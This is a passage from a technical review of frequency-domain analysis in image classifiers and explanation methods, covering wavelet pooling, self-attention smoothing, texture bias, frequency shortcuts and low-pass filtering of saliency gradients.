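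Li, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, tested the idea on full-size ImageNet photographs. Their WaveCNets use the discrete wavelet transform, which splits a feature map into a half-size low band and three half-size high bands for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. With the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, the low band is essentially the average of each 2 by 2 block, and the high bands are differences within the block. WaveCNets keep only the low band wherever the original network would shrink its feature maps.

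| Accuracy on ImageNet, % | Original downsampling | Low band only, Haar wavelet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 73.37 | 74.10 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 71.47 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30 | 74.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 76.89 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 78.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.65 | 75.27 |

Every network improved. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the original networks evaluate some convolutions only at every second position, while WaveCNets evaluate them at every position. But with the longest Daubechies wavelet that Li and colleagues tried, accuracy fell to 68.74% in ResNet-18 and 73.95% in ResNet-50, below the originals, even though these networks also kept only a low band. Accuracy therefore differed more between two low-pass filters than between filtering and not filtering. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the wavelet's asymmetry.

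Dropping the high bands also made most of the networks less sensitive to noise in the photographs, and Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) kept the design in a later version, *WaveCNet*. This benefit doesn't extend to deliberate attacks. Grabinski and colleagues retested wavelet pooling in networks trained on images altered by a simple attack. Under a stronger attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.92% in a small ResNet and to zero in a wider one, compared with 36.69% and 38.37% for FrequencyLowCut pooling.

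None of these methods filters the final feature maps, so the 7 by 7 maps at the end of VGG-16 keep all their frequencies. DVE splits these maps, so even a large gain from low-pass pooling wouldn't show that DVE's high band is unnecessary.

### Putting the high band back

Training a network with the discarded frequencies restored is a more direct test of whether they were useful. Grabinski and colleagues added a second path to FrequencyLowCut pooling, which extracted the high band, shrank it by skipping positions, and added it to the low band. When the network was trained to resist attacks, this raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 84.81% to 85.38%. Adding back the whole unfiltered map instead gave 85.37%. Accuracy under attack was slightly lower with either addition. They decided against the extra path because it also slowed training, from 34.6 to 45.2 seconds per epoch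 for the high band.

The gain of about half a point probably underestimates what the high band can contribute. Skipping positions aliases the high frequencies, so the later layers receive them scrambled and mixed with the real low band.

Li and colleagues tried two ways of returning the high bands in ResNet-18. Averaging all four bands gave 70.06% with the Haar wavelet, compared with 71.47% for the low band alone. They explain that noise from the high bands damages the low one. The arithmetic suggests a simpler description. For a 2 by 2 block with the values $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the four Haar bands are

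$$\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad \frac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad \frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad \frac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

The four bands add up to $2a$, so their average is $a/2$. Averaging them keeps one value in four and halves it, which is ordinary downsampling by skipping positions. The result is unsurprisingly close to the original ResNet-18's 69.76%.

Keeping the four bands as separate channels is a fairer test, because the next layer can learn what to do with each. This raised accuracy by 0.11 to 0.77 points across the six wavelets tested, and to 71.94% with the Haar wavelet. It also increased the parameter count from 11.69 million to 21.62 million. A ResNet-34 that kept only the low band had 21.80 million parameters and reached 74.35%, so using the extra parameters for depth helped much more. The high bands seem to contain some usable information, but less than one might expect given that they make up three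 quarters of the data.

Octave convolution, from *Drop an Octave* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2019), stores some of a layer's feature maps at full resolution and the rest at half. The two groups exchange information at every layer. The designer fixes the share at half resolution in advance, and training determines what each group contains.

| Share of feature maps at half resolution | 0 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
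|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, % | 77.0 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 76.7 |

With three quarters of its maps at half resolution, the network lost only 0.3 points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains with smaller shares of half-resolution maps to combining resolutions and to a wider view of the image, since a filter of the same size covers twice the distance on a half-resolution map. Exchange between the full- and half-resolution groups also improved accuracy. With half the maps in each group, accuracy was 77.4% with exchange in both directions, 76.4% with either direction alone and 76.0% with none.

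Chen and colleagues call the groups low-frequency and high-frequency, but their method splits the channels, not the frequency spectrum. In a Fourier analysis, they found no high frequencies in the half-resolution group, as expected, but both low and high frequencies in the other. So the high-frequency group isn't a high band in DVE's sense, and the network always has some maps that can keep fine detail. The experiment shows that most channels don't need full resolution, but not that the network can do without high frequencies.

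### The missing test at the last layer

A network can also learn to classify from high frequencies alone. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) splits a network's features into two bands during training to make the network more robust to attacks. It reports 76.56% accuracy when the network uses only the high-frequency features, before a further step adjusts them. If the high band excludes the zero-frequency component and the network ends in average pooling, this result requires a nonlinear step between the split and the pooling.

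Both bands can thus carry enough information for good classification, given suitable training. Neither result shows how much an ordinary classifier relies on each band. A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that removes each band from the last feature maps of a trained classifier and measures the change in the class score. For a ResNet, the outcome follows from the arithmetic of average pooling, but for VGG-16 someone would have to measure it.

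Comparing the network's accuracy on each band alone would be biased against the high band. VGG-16's final feature maps come from a ReLU, so its fully connected layers were trained only on values of zero or more. A Gaussian low band stays in this range, apart from tiny deviations, but a high band also contains substantial negative values. The network might therefore score badly on the high band even if that band contained all the evidence.

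Retraining the three fully connected layers on each band separately, with the convolutional layers fixed, would reduce this problem. If accuracy recovered fully on the high band, the initial drop would have come from unfamiliar values. If it didn't, the high band alone would probably lack information that the classifier needs. Retraining would change the classifier whose decision we wanted to explain, so the results before and after retraining would both be worth reporting. Removing only a small fraction of each band at a time, with the weights unchanged, would also keep the inputs closer to those the original network was trained on.

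### Class activation maps from separate bands

Researchers have made CAMs from separate frequency bands for a different purpose, weakly supervised segmentation, in which a network learns to outline objects from photographs that come only with labels such as "horse" or "bottle". Many methods begin with CAMs as rough outlines and then improve them. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *FFR*, developed Frequency Feature Rectification for networks based on a vision transformer, which divides a photograph into patches and weakens high frequencies as it mixes information between the patches. They argue that these weakened features cause the later part of the network to make errors along object boundaries.

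*FFR* splits the feature map in the decoder, the later part of the network, and makes a CAM from each band. It reports that the high-band CAMs wrongly mark boundary regions and parts of the background, while the low-band CAMs have clear boundaries but leave some of the object's interior unmarked. For example, in a photograph of a bottle, the high-band map spreads over the edge and the background, and the low-band map is incomplete. The method uses the more reliable low-band features to correct the high-band ones.

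Some of the high-band errors may come from the filter. The high band of an evenly marked object contains only its edges, as in the plateau example, where the values ran from −1 to 1. The filter would produce this rim with any classifier. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for display, the zeros become 0.5 and an empty background looks half active. Blurring an evenly marked object leaves its interior intact, so the incomplete interiors in the low-band maps more likely come from what the network learned than from the filter.

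*FFR* also compares four cut-offs on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects. The score is the mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and annotated regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. A larger cut-off assigns more of the spectrum to the low band.

| Cut-off | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
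| Overlap of the CAM, % | 60.2 | 68.2 | 73.1 | 76.8 |
| Overlap of the final segmentation, % | 57.3 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 74.8 |

The table lists the first setting as a cut-off of 0.1, but the text describes it as the original feature map with no frequencies removed. If the text is right, the frequency split improved the CAM by up to 16.6 points. If the table is right, there is no unfiltered baseline, and the results show only that a very small low band works badly. According to the text, cut-offs above 0.4 would leave too much noise in the low band, but the table has no results for them. The score was still rising by 3.7 points at the last step, so 0.4 may not be the best choice.

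A year later, *Frequency-Aware Affinity for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave the high band a more positive role. Its method estimates which patches belong together and uses these relations, called affinities, to spread a CAM from the patches it already marks to related ones. Low-band affinities make the CAM more consistent inside an object, and high-band affinities help to preserve the object's boundary. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a band that produces a poor CAM on its own can still help to decide whether two neighbouring patches belong to the same object.

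*Frequency-Aware Affinity for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* extracts the low band with a binary mask and subtracts it from the original features to get the high band, so the two always add up exactly to the original. In its ablation, masks that select reliable relations between patches raise CAM overlap from 77.1% to 79.1%. This comparison keeps both frequency bands throughout, so it doesn't measure how much either contributes. The 79.1% also isn't comparable with the 76.8% in *FFR*, because one comes from training photographs and the other from validation photographs.

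High overlap with the object is a good goal for segmentation but not for explaining a classification. An explanation should show exactly the most discriminative regions, although Yang, Qiu and colleagues describe it as a weakness that CAMs tend to mark only these. If the label "zebra" depended only on a patch of stripes covering a third of the animal, a map of exactly this patch would get an overlap of 33%, while a map of the whole zebra would get 100%. Both methods train the network to produce fuller maps, so they improve this score partly by changing what the network computes.

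## What is known about the frequency content of learned visual features?

Researchers have asked three questions about frequency in learned features: which frequencies the feature maps contain, which frequencies of the photograph one can recover from the features, and which frequencies of the photograph the prediction depends on. The answers can differ even for a single feature map. In the earlier stripe example, the pooled map had only a zero-frequency component but still showed that the photograph contained fine stripes. Whether the classifier used those stripes would depend on later layers. Several apparent contradictions in the literature come from comparing answers to different questions.

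### Convolution, self-attention and feature-map spectra

Most measurements of feature-map spectra compare convolutional networks with vision transformers. A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Taking the same entry from every token and arranging these values by patch position gives a feature map.

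Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, compared each feature map's amplitude at the highest frequency, where the values alternate from cell to cell, with its amplitude at zero frequency. Their measure is the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second, with amplitudes averaged over the channels. By this measure, a ResNet strengthened high frequencies and a vision transformer weakened them. Inside the transformer, the MLPs raised the measure, and self-attention lowered it except in the earliest layers. Park and Kim concluded that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter and convolution as a high-pass filter.

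An MLP can change a feature map's spatial spectrum even though it processes each token separately. It can subtract one channel from another with the same average, which leaves only their differences, and its nonlinear step can sharpen peaks.

The measure is relative to the average, so it can fall without any loss of detail. In the row 1, 1, 1, 8, 1, 1, 1, the zero-frequency amplitude is 14 and all the others are 7, so the difference in their logarithms is −0.69. Adding 4 to every cell raises the zero-frequency amplitude to 42 and leaves the others at 7. The difference drops to −1.79, although the peak is still 7 higher than its surroundings.

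Layers of a ResNet are also hard to compare because the grid shrinks with depth, so its highest frequency corresponds to a coarser pattern in the photograph. Photographs have more energy at low frequencies, so shrinking one would by itself raise Park and Kim's measure. The grid in the original vision transformer stays the same size throughout, which makes the contrast between attention and MLPs more trustworthy than the contrast between early and late layers of a ResNet.

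The change of grid also helps to reconcile Park and Kim's result with *Inception Transformer* (Si, Yu and colleagues, 2022). *Inception Transformer* starts from the premise that lower layers capture high-frequency details and upper layers capture low-frequency global information. Its network sends some channels through convolution and max pooling and the rest through self-attention, with a larger share going to self-attention in deeper layers. The smallest version reached 83.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S, a plain transformer of similar size. This doesn't show that the premise holds in ordinary networks, but it is plausible for a ResNet if "low" means low frequency relative to the photograph rather than the feature map's own grid. A ResNet's upper maps are too coarse to follow fine image patterns, even if neighbouring cells differ strongly.

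A convolution can act as a low-pass or a high-pass filter. The simple blur and the stripe filter −1, 2, −1 from the earlier examples both span three cells, but the blur removes an alternating pattern and the stripe filter amplifies it. Yun, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception*, found that filter size also matters. They treated the cells as points in a network of connections and ran 240 simulations with random weights on 16 by 16 grids. Large filters behaved like low-pass filters, much as self-attention did, while small ones also passed some middle and high frequencies. Trained weights, however, can be far from random. Among Kashyap's segmentation networks, the convolutional one had the smallest share of high-frequency energy, which is another reason not to infer a spectrum from the type of architecture.

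### The self-attention theorem

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that every self-attention matrix is a low-pass filter, in a particular sense of the term. Write $A$ for the matrix of attention weights and $z$ for one channel of the tokens. Their definition requires that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{HC}[A^t z]\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{DC}[A^t z]\rVert}=0,$$

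where DC is the zero-frequency component and HC is everything else. "High frequency" here therefore includes even a wave that repeats once across the photograph.

The proof uses two properties of the softmax function, which produces the attention weights: they are all positive, and each token's weights add up to one. Every output is therefore a weighted average of all the inputs. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 0 and 8, and each gives a weight of ½ to itself and ¼ to each of the others. One application gives 2, 2, 4, the next gives 2.5, 2.5, 3, and the values keep converging. The result doesn't depend on how the network computes the attention scores, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues extend it to a sequence of different attention matrices. (The definition fails for some inputs whose average is zero. With these weights, −1, 0, 1 shrinks to −0.25, 0, 0.25, but the zero-frequency component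 is already zero, so the ratio has no limit.)

The theorem implies little about a single layer. For example, if eight tokens have the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the odd-numbered tokens attend almost entirely to the left half and the even-numbered ones to the right half, the output is close to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. One step of attention has turned a coarse pattern into the finest one the row can hold. A second step with the same weights gives about 0.5 everywhere.

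Wang, Zheng and colleagues also limit how much high-frequency content one self-attention layer can pass on:

$$\lVert \mathrm{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)]\rVert_F\le\sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\lVert W_V\rVert_2\,\lVert \mathrm{HC}[X]\rVert_F .$$

Here $X$ contains all the tokens, $n$ is their number, $\alpha$ is the largest absolute attention score before the softmax, and $W_V$ is the matrix that transforms the tokens' values. With 196 tokens and $\alpha=1$, the square root is about 2.7. The bound then guarantees a reduction only if $W_V$ shrinks every vector to less than 37% of its length. With $\alpha=3$, the limit falls to 9%.

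Transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With these, the factor in the bound is always above one, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues nevertheless argued that high frequencies are inevitably diluted with depth, because no other part of the transformer strengthens them separately. Park and Kim, however, noted that the theorem doesn't guarantee low-pass behaviour for whole attention blocks.

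### Why smoothing isn't inevitable

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, refuted the argument that differences between tokens inevitably die out. They analysed a simplified transformer with a residual connection and the same weights in every layer. They showed that the outcome depends on the value and projection weights, which scale the attention output before the layer adds it to its input.

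In the example with three tokens, a layer that adds $h$ times the attention output to its input multiplies the average by $1+h$ and the differences between tokens by $1+h/4$. The table gives the range of the three values, divided by their average.

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without a residual connection | 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| With a residual connection, $h=1$ | 3 | 1.88 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
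| With a residual connection, $h=-0.5$ | 3 | 5.25 | 9.19 | 16.08 |

With a negative $h$, the layer subtracts part of the blurred signal from the original, which is how DVE gets its high band. Even with $h=1$, the range grows from 8 to 10 to 12.5. The detail gets stronger in absolute terms, but the average grows faster, so Park and Kim's measure would show smoothing.

Tokens can become more or less alike with depth in trained models. Dovonon and colleagues found that they became more alike in four vision transformers trained on ImageNet and less alike in a small transformer trained on CIFAR, while in a language model they alternated between the two. Their mathematical analysis omits the MLPs and normalization layers, although they observed that the sign of the normalization weights affects how much a model smooths out differences between tokens.

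Engineers still treat smoothing as a practical problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues split the attention matrix into a plain average and a remainder, then learned how much to amplify the remainder during training. This and a similar change to the feature maps raised DeiT's accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) creates a high-pass filter by subtracting attention's frequency response from that of a filter that passes all frequencies, and mixes it back in separately for each region.

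### Which image frequencies can a probe recover?

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a representation's numbers, fitted to predict some property of the input. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) fitted linear probes to three vision transformers without changing the models. Two were versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and the third was DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

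Kitessa and Zhao took 10,000 photographs each from ImageNet and COCO, converted them to greyscale and faded out the borders to avoid artifacts. They then divided each photograph's spectrum into 12 bands, each covering a wider range of frequencies than the one below. For each band, a probe predicted the band's share of the photograph's energy, excluding the zero-frequency component. They fitted the probes on 80% of the photographs and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual shares on the rest. The table gives the average correlation over the 12 bands for ImageNet.

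| Model | Stem | Middle | Before the output stage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

With the COCO photographs included, the average correlation was 0.26 to 0.42 at the stem, the first step, which converts patches into tokens. It rose to 0.71 to 0.76 in the middle layers, then fell by 17 to 27% before the output stage. The introduction to *Beyond Compression* places the largest losses in the middle layers, but the results show a peak there. The middle layers scored higher than the stem in every band, including the highest, which would not be expected if self-attention simply erased high frequencies layer by layer.

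The stem's low scores may come from averaging rather than a loss of detail. The stem applies the same linear filters to every patch, and Kitessa and Zhao averaged its tokens before fitting the probes. Averaging cancels most waves because they reach different patches at different points in their cycle. The oscillating filter responses in the earlier stripe example averaged to zero for the same reason.

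*ResVision* (2026) tests the individual tokens of a vision-language model and finds the opposite trend. After the patch projection, a linear readout could reconstruct waves with up to 16 repeats per token, the most that a token's 32 pixels can hold. After the full encoder, the limit fell to 0.77 repeats per token, or one every 42 pixels. Both results can be right because reconstructing a wave requires knowing where its light and dark parts lie, while Kitessa and Zhao's probes only had to predict how much energy a band contained. Later layers may preserve information about how much fine detail is present but lose its exact position.

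A probe could also predict frequency content from information about what the photograph shows. If photographs of zebras tend to have more energy at high frequencies, a probe could predict some of that energy from a representation that only identified the animal. So a high correlation doesn't prove that the features preserve the stripes, or that the model uses frequency for anything.

Kitessa and Zhao compared CLIP's final step, which reduces the number of dimensions (for example from 1,024 to 768), with 20 random projections of the same size and found almost no difference in any frequency band. At DINOv2's output stage, the score dropped by 0.087 on ImageNet and 0.073 on COCO, most strongly at low to middle frequencies. But this drop is the difference between the average of the patch tokens and a separate summary token from the same layer. It shows that frequency content is harder to recover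 from the summary token with a linear probe, which is slightly different from a loss between two successive layers.

### Which image frequencies do predictions depend on?

Much of the early evidence comes from the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split these images into low and high bands at 12 cycles per image. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 recognized both the original and the high band, which looks almost meaningless to a person, but misclassified the low band, which looks nearly normal. These examples prove that high frequencies can decide a prediction, but they don't show how often this happens, because Wang, Wu and colleagues selected them to illustrate the effect.

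The same researchers also trained networks on one band and tested them on complete pictures. With cutoffs between 4 and 16 repeats, networks trained on the low band reached 61.7% to 77.1% accuracy, while those trained on the high band reached 9.2% to 20.0%, where guessing gives 10%. The low band generalizes better here, but the test favours it because the networks trained on the high band were not trained on the strong low frequencies in complete pictures.

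In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) tested ordinary networks on only the high frequencies of images. Accuracy was 43.2% with frequencies above 10 repeats, 27.2% above 12 and 10.5% above 16. Early in training, the gradients were strongest at low frequencies, but this peak moved to high frequencies within about 20 epochs. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 epochs.

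To find the cause, Lin and colleagues made two versions of CIFAR-10 with extra high-frequency energy. One used the same filters for all classes, and the other used different filters for each class, which made the added pattern a clue to the label. When they tested each trained network on frequencies above 12 repeats, accuracy was 15.5% with the shared filters and 68.2% with the class-specific ones. Early in training, however, the gradients followed the spectrum of the images in both cases. The amount of energy in a band thus affects what a network learns first, but the band helps separate the classes only if its content differs consistently between them.

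Networks have no built-in preference for low frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, created artificial images in four classes, one of which contained frequencies from a single band. A ResNet-18 learned this class first in all four versions of the data, even when the band was the highest.

Whether a frequency counts as high also depends on the image's width in pixels. Twelve repeats is three quarters of the maximum for a 32-pixel row, but it is a coarse pattern in a 224-pixel photograph. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) found that people recognizing objects in photographs of that size are typically most sensitive to noise at 28 to 56 repeats.

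The researchers tested 14 people and 76 networks on 1,100 photographs from 16 categories. They converted the photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise limited to one of seven frequency bands. For each band, they found the noise level that reduced accuracy to 50%, and they fitted a bell curve to these thresholds. The curve was 1.00 octave wide for people, where an octave is a doubling of frequency. For networks, the width ranged from 2.30 octaves in a vision transformer to 5.98 in a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. The paper summarizes the network widths as two to four times the human width, but the ResNet-50's is almost six times.

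Noise, like filtering, can disrupt a network just because the input is unfamiliar. A wide curve therefore shows that noise disrupts networks across a wide range of frequencies, but the networks may not find evidence at all of them. Subramanian and colleagues note that, in people, removing frequencies gives different results from masking them with noise.

### Texture bias and the case against it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known account of what convolutional networks rely on. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and recorded which of the two determined the answer. People chose the shape 99% of the time. When Subramanian and colleagues ran the same test on their 76 networks, most chose the shape 10 to 20% of the time, although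 vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks did so more often. Networks with narrower noise curves tended to choose the shape more often. The width, centre and height of the curve together explained 51% of the variation between networks in how often they chose it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outlines, and that they filled the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to use. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A forced choice between conflicting cues also can't show how much a network depends on either cue in a normal photograph.

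Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. They cut photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
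|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The large difference between the two ResNet-50s supports the second conclusion well, since both have the same architecture. The first conclusion depends on how strongly each change affects the cue it targets. With almost the same settings, the bilateral filter left 49% of the high-frequency energy, so much of the texture may have survived. Shuffling, however, also adds false edges wherever two pieces meet.

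The size of the pieces matters for DVE. In a 224-pixel photograph, each piece of a 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, slightly more than the 32 pixels that one final cell covers. A ResNet's average pooling ignores the order of the final cells, so most of the damage must come from earlier layers whose filters respond across the cuts. The outline of an ear or a wheel can therefore determine the value inside a cell, and splitting the final map by frequency can't separate that outline from the texture that contributes to the same value.

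How much a network relies on each cue also depends on the task. In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those for medical images relied more on colour.

### Frequency shortcuts for particular classes

Averages over all classes can hide large differences between them. A frequency shortcut is a small set of image frequencies that a network relies on to recognize one class. To find such sets, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the photographs of a class and recorded how much the network's error increased. They then kept the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect and deleted the rest from photographs of both that class and the others.

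| Class and network | Class recognized, % | Other photographs given this label, % |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra, ResNet-18 | 80 | 11.8 |
| Zebra, VGG-16 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Container ship, ResNet-18 | 54 | 18.9 |
| Container ship, VGG-16 | 70 | 42.0 |
| Siamese cat, ResNet-18 | 80 | 3.6 |
| Siamese cat, ResNet-18 trained with altered textures | 98 | 54.7 |

These networks learned only ten classes, but the ResNet-18 could recognize most zebras from 5% of the frequencies, while VGG-16, the network used for DVE, could not. Two networks with almost equal accuracy can therefore depend on frequency in different ways for the same class. Training with altered textures, which emphasizes shape, removed the zebra shortcut but created a shape-based one for Siamese cats.

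The network also labels many filtered photographs of other classes "container ship", which Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues take as a sign that the retained frequencies are specific to that class. But the network might give this label to any heavily filtered photograph. Testing it on photographs that keep a random 5% of frequencies would help to distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also tested the networks on paintings, toys and other renditions of related objects, and counted "zebra" as the right answer for a horse. The ResNet-18 gave that answer for only 3% of the horses. The researchers interpret this as a failure to learn the animal's shape, though not labelling a horse "zebra" is arguably correct. Their photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes, which the network labelled "zebra" with high confidence, is more convincing.

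In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet collection. Most of these shortcuts corresponded to textures. They helped the networks on new test sets that kept the original textures but hurt them on renditions such as drawings. A network can therefore seem to generalize well because the test images contain its shortcut.

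### Shape and texture in the low and high bands

Park and Kim equated low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, a common shorthand that fails even for a single row of pixels. The table gives the Fourier amplitudes of two such rows, one across the edge of a large object (pixel values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and one across a striped texture (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1).

| Repeats across the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
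|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of an object | 4 | 2.61 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Striped texture | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |

A filter that removes everything above two repeats leaves the texture unchanged but damages the edge. Blurring real photographs has a similar effect. When Burgert and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur, high-frequency energy fell to 31% of the original and their score for preserved shape fell to 66%. A cruder blur reduced these to 15% and 36%. The bilateral filter preserved more shape because it accounts for differences in brightness, which no fixed frequency filter can do.

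The high band can also carry useful information, since CIFAR-10 networks can recognize some pictures from high frequencies alone. Any isolated response in a feature map is partly in the high band, whether it comes from a zebra's eye or from one of the stickers in Raju and Lipasti's traffic-sign experiment.

In a feature map, the usual association of texture with high spatial frequencies and shape with low ones can reverse. When a map responds evenly across a zebra's striped flank, the texture is mostly in the low band and the shape is mostly in the high band.

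## Do other frequency-based explanations locate evidence more reliably?

Most later frequency-based explanations have two advantages over DVE: they depend on the class they explain, and their developers tested them numerically. Few filter feature maps. Some filter the gradient of the class score, and others split the photograph into frequency components and estimate how much the score depends on each. It is hard to say whether they locate evidence more reliably, because test results depend heavily on what the test removes from the image and what replaces it.

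### Low-pass filtering the gradient

The simplest gradient explanation, usually called saliency, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. The resulting full-resolution map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, but it tends to look grainy. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced much of the grain to max pooling and proposed FORGrad, which removes the grain with a low-pass filter.

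Suppose max pooling turns the row 5, 4, 2, 6 into 5 and 6, and both outputs raise the class score equally. A tiny change to the 4 or the 2 has no effect, so the gradient along the row is 1, 0, 0, 1. With average pooling, the gradient would be 0.5 everywhere. Muzellec and colleagues found checkerboard patterns in the gradients of a ResNet50 and a VGG-16 after max pooling, and much weaker ones with average pooling. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, which suggests that the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training.

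FORGrad takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, removes the frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the rest back. Any gradient-based explanation method can use the filtered gradient. The best cut-off differs between networks and methods, so Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of values for each combination on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest faithfulness score. They reported results on 1,280 other photographs.

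In one example, the best cut-off was 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering. If 10 means 10 repeats per image, the finest pattern left in the gradient repeats about every 22 pixels. The filter therefore removes much more than pixel-level grain, and the map becomes almost as coarse as Grad-CAM's.

The filtered maps still depend on the class as much as the original maps do. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the parameter-randomization test, and filtering didn't change which methods passed.

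### Insertion and deletion

The faithfulness score combines the deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels in the map's order of importance. Write $x$ for the photograph, $b$ for the baseline image that fills in for missing pixels (for example a black one), $p_c$ for the probability of the class and $n$ for the number of steps. The scores are

$$D=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}p_c(x\text{ without its top }k),\qquad I=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}p_c(b\text{ with the top }k\text{ of }x),$$

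and the faithfulness score is $F=I-D$. A good map has low deletion and high insertion.

For example, if an image has four patches and deleting them in order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, then $D=0.32$. If inserting them gives 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then $I=0.58$ and $F=0.26$. The score depends only on the ranking, so squaring every value in a map of positive numbers wouldn't change it. If both tests use the same baseline, reversing the ranking swaps $I$ and $D$, so a completely random ranking should score zero on average.

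The table shows the faithfulness scores before and after filtering. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the photograph and multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the photograph, SquareGrad averages their squares, and VarGrad computes their variance.

| Faithfulness, before → after | ResNet50V2 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
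|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.34 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

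Filtering clearly helps the weaker methods on the ResNet. It does little for most methods on the vision transformer, which has no max pooling. On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, most scores rise but stay close to zero, while the score for integrated gradients falls, even though leaving the gradient unfiltered was one of the options.

RISE, which covers random parts of the photograph and records the effect on the prediction, scored 0.41 on the ResNet, higher than any gradient method. But it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for filtered saliency.

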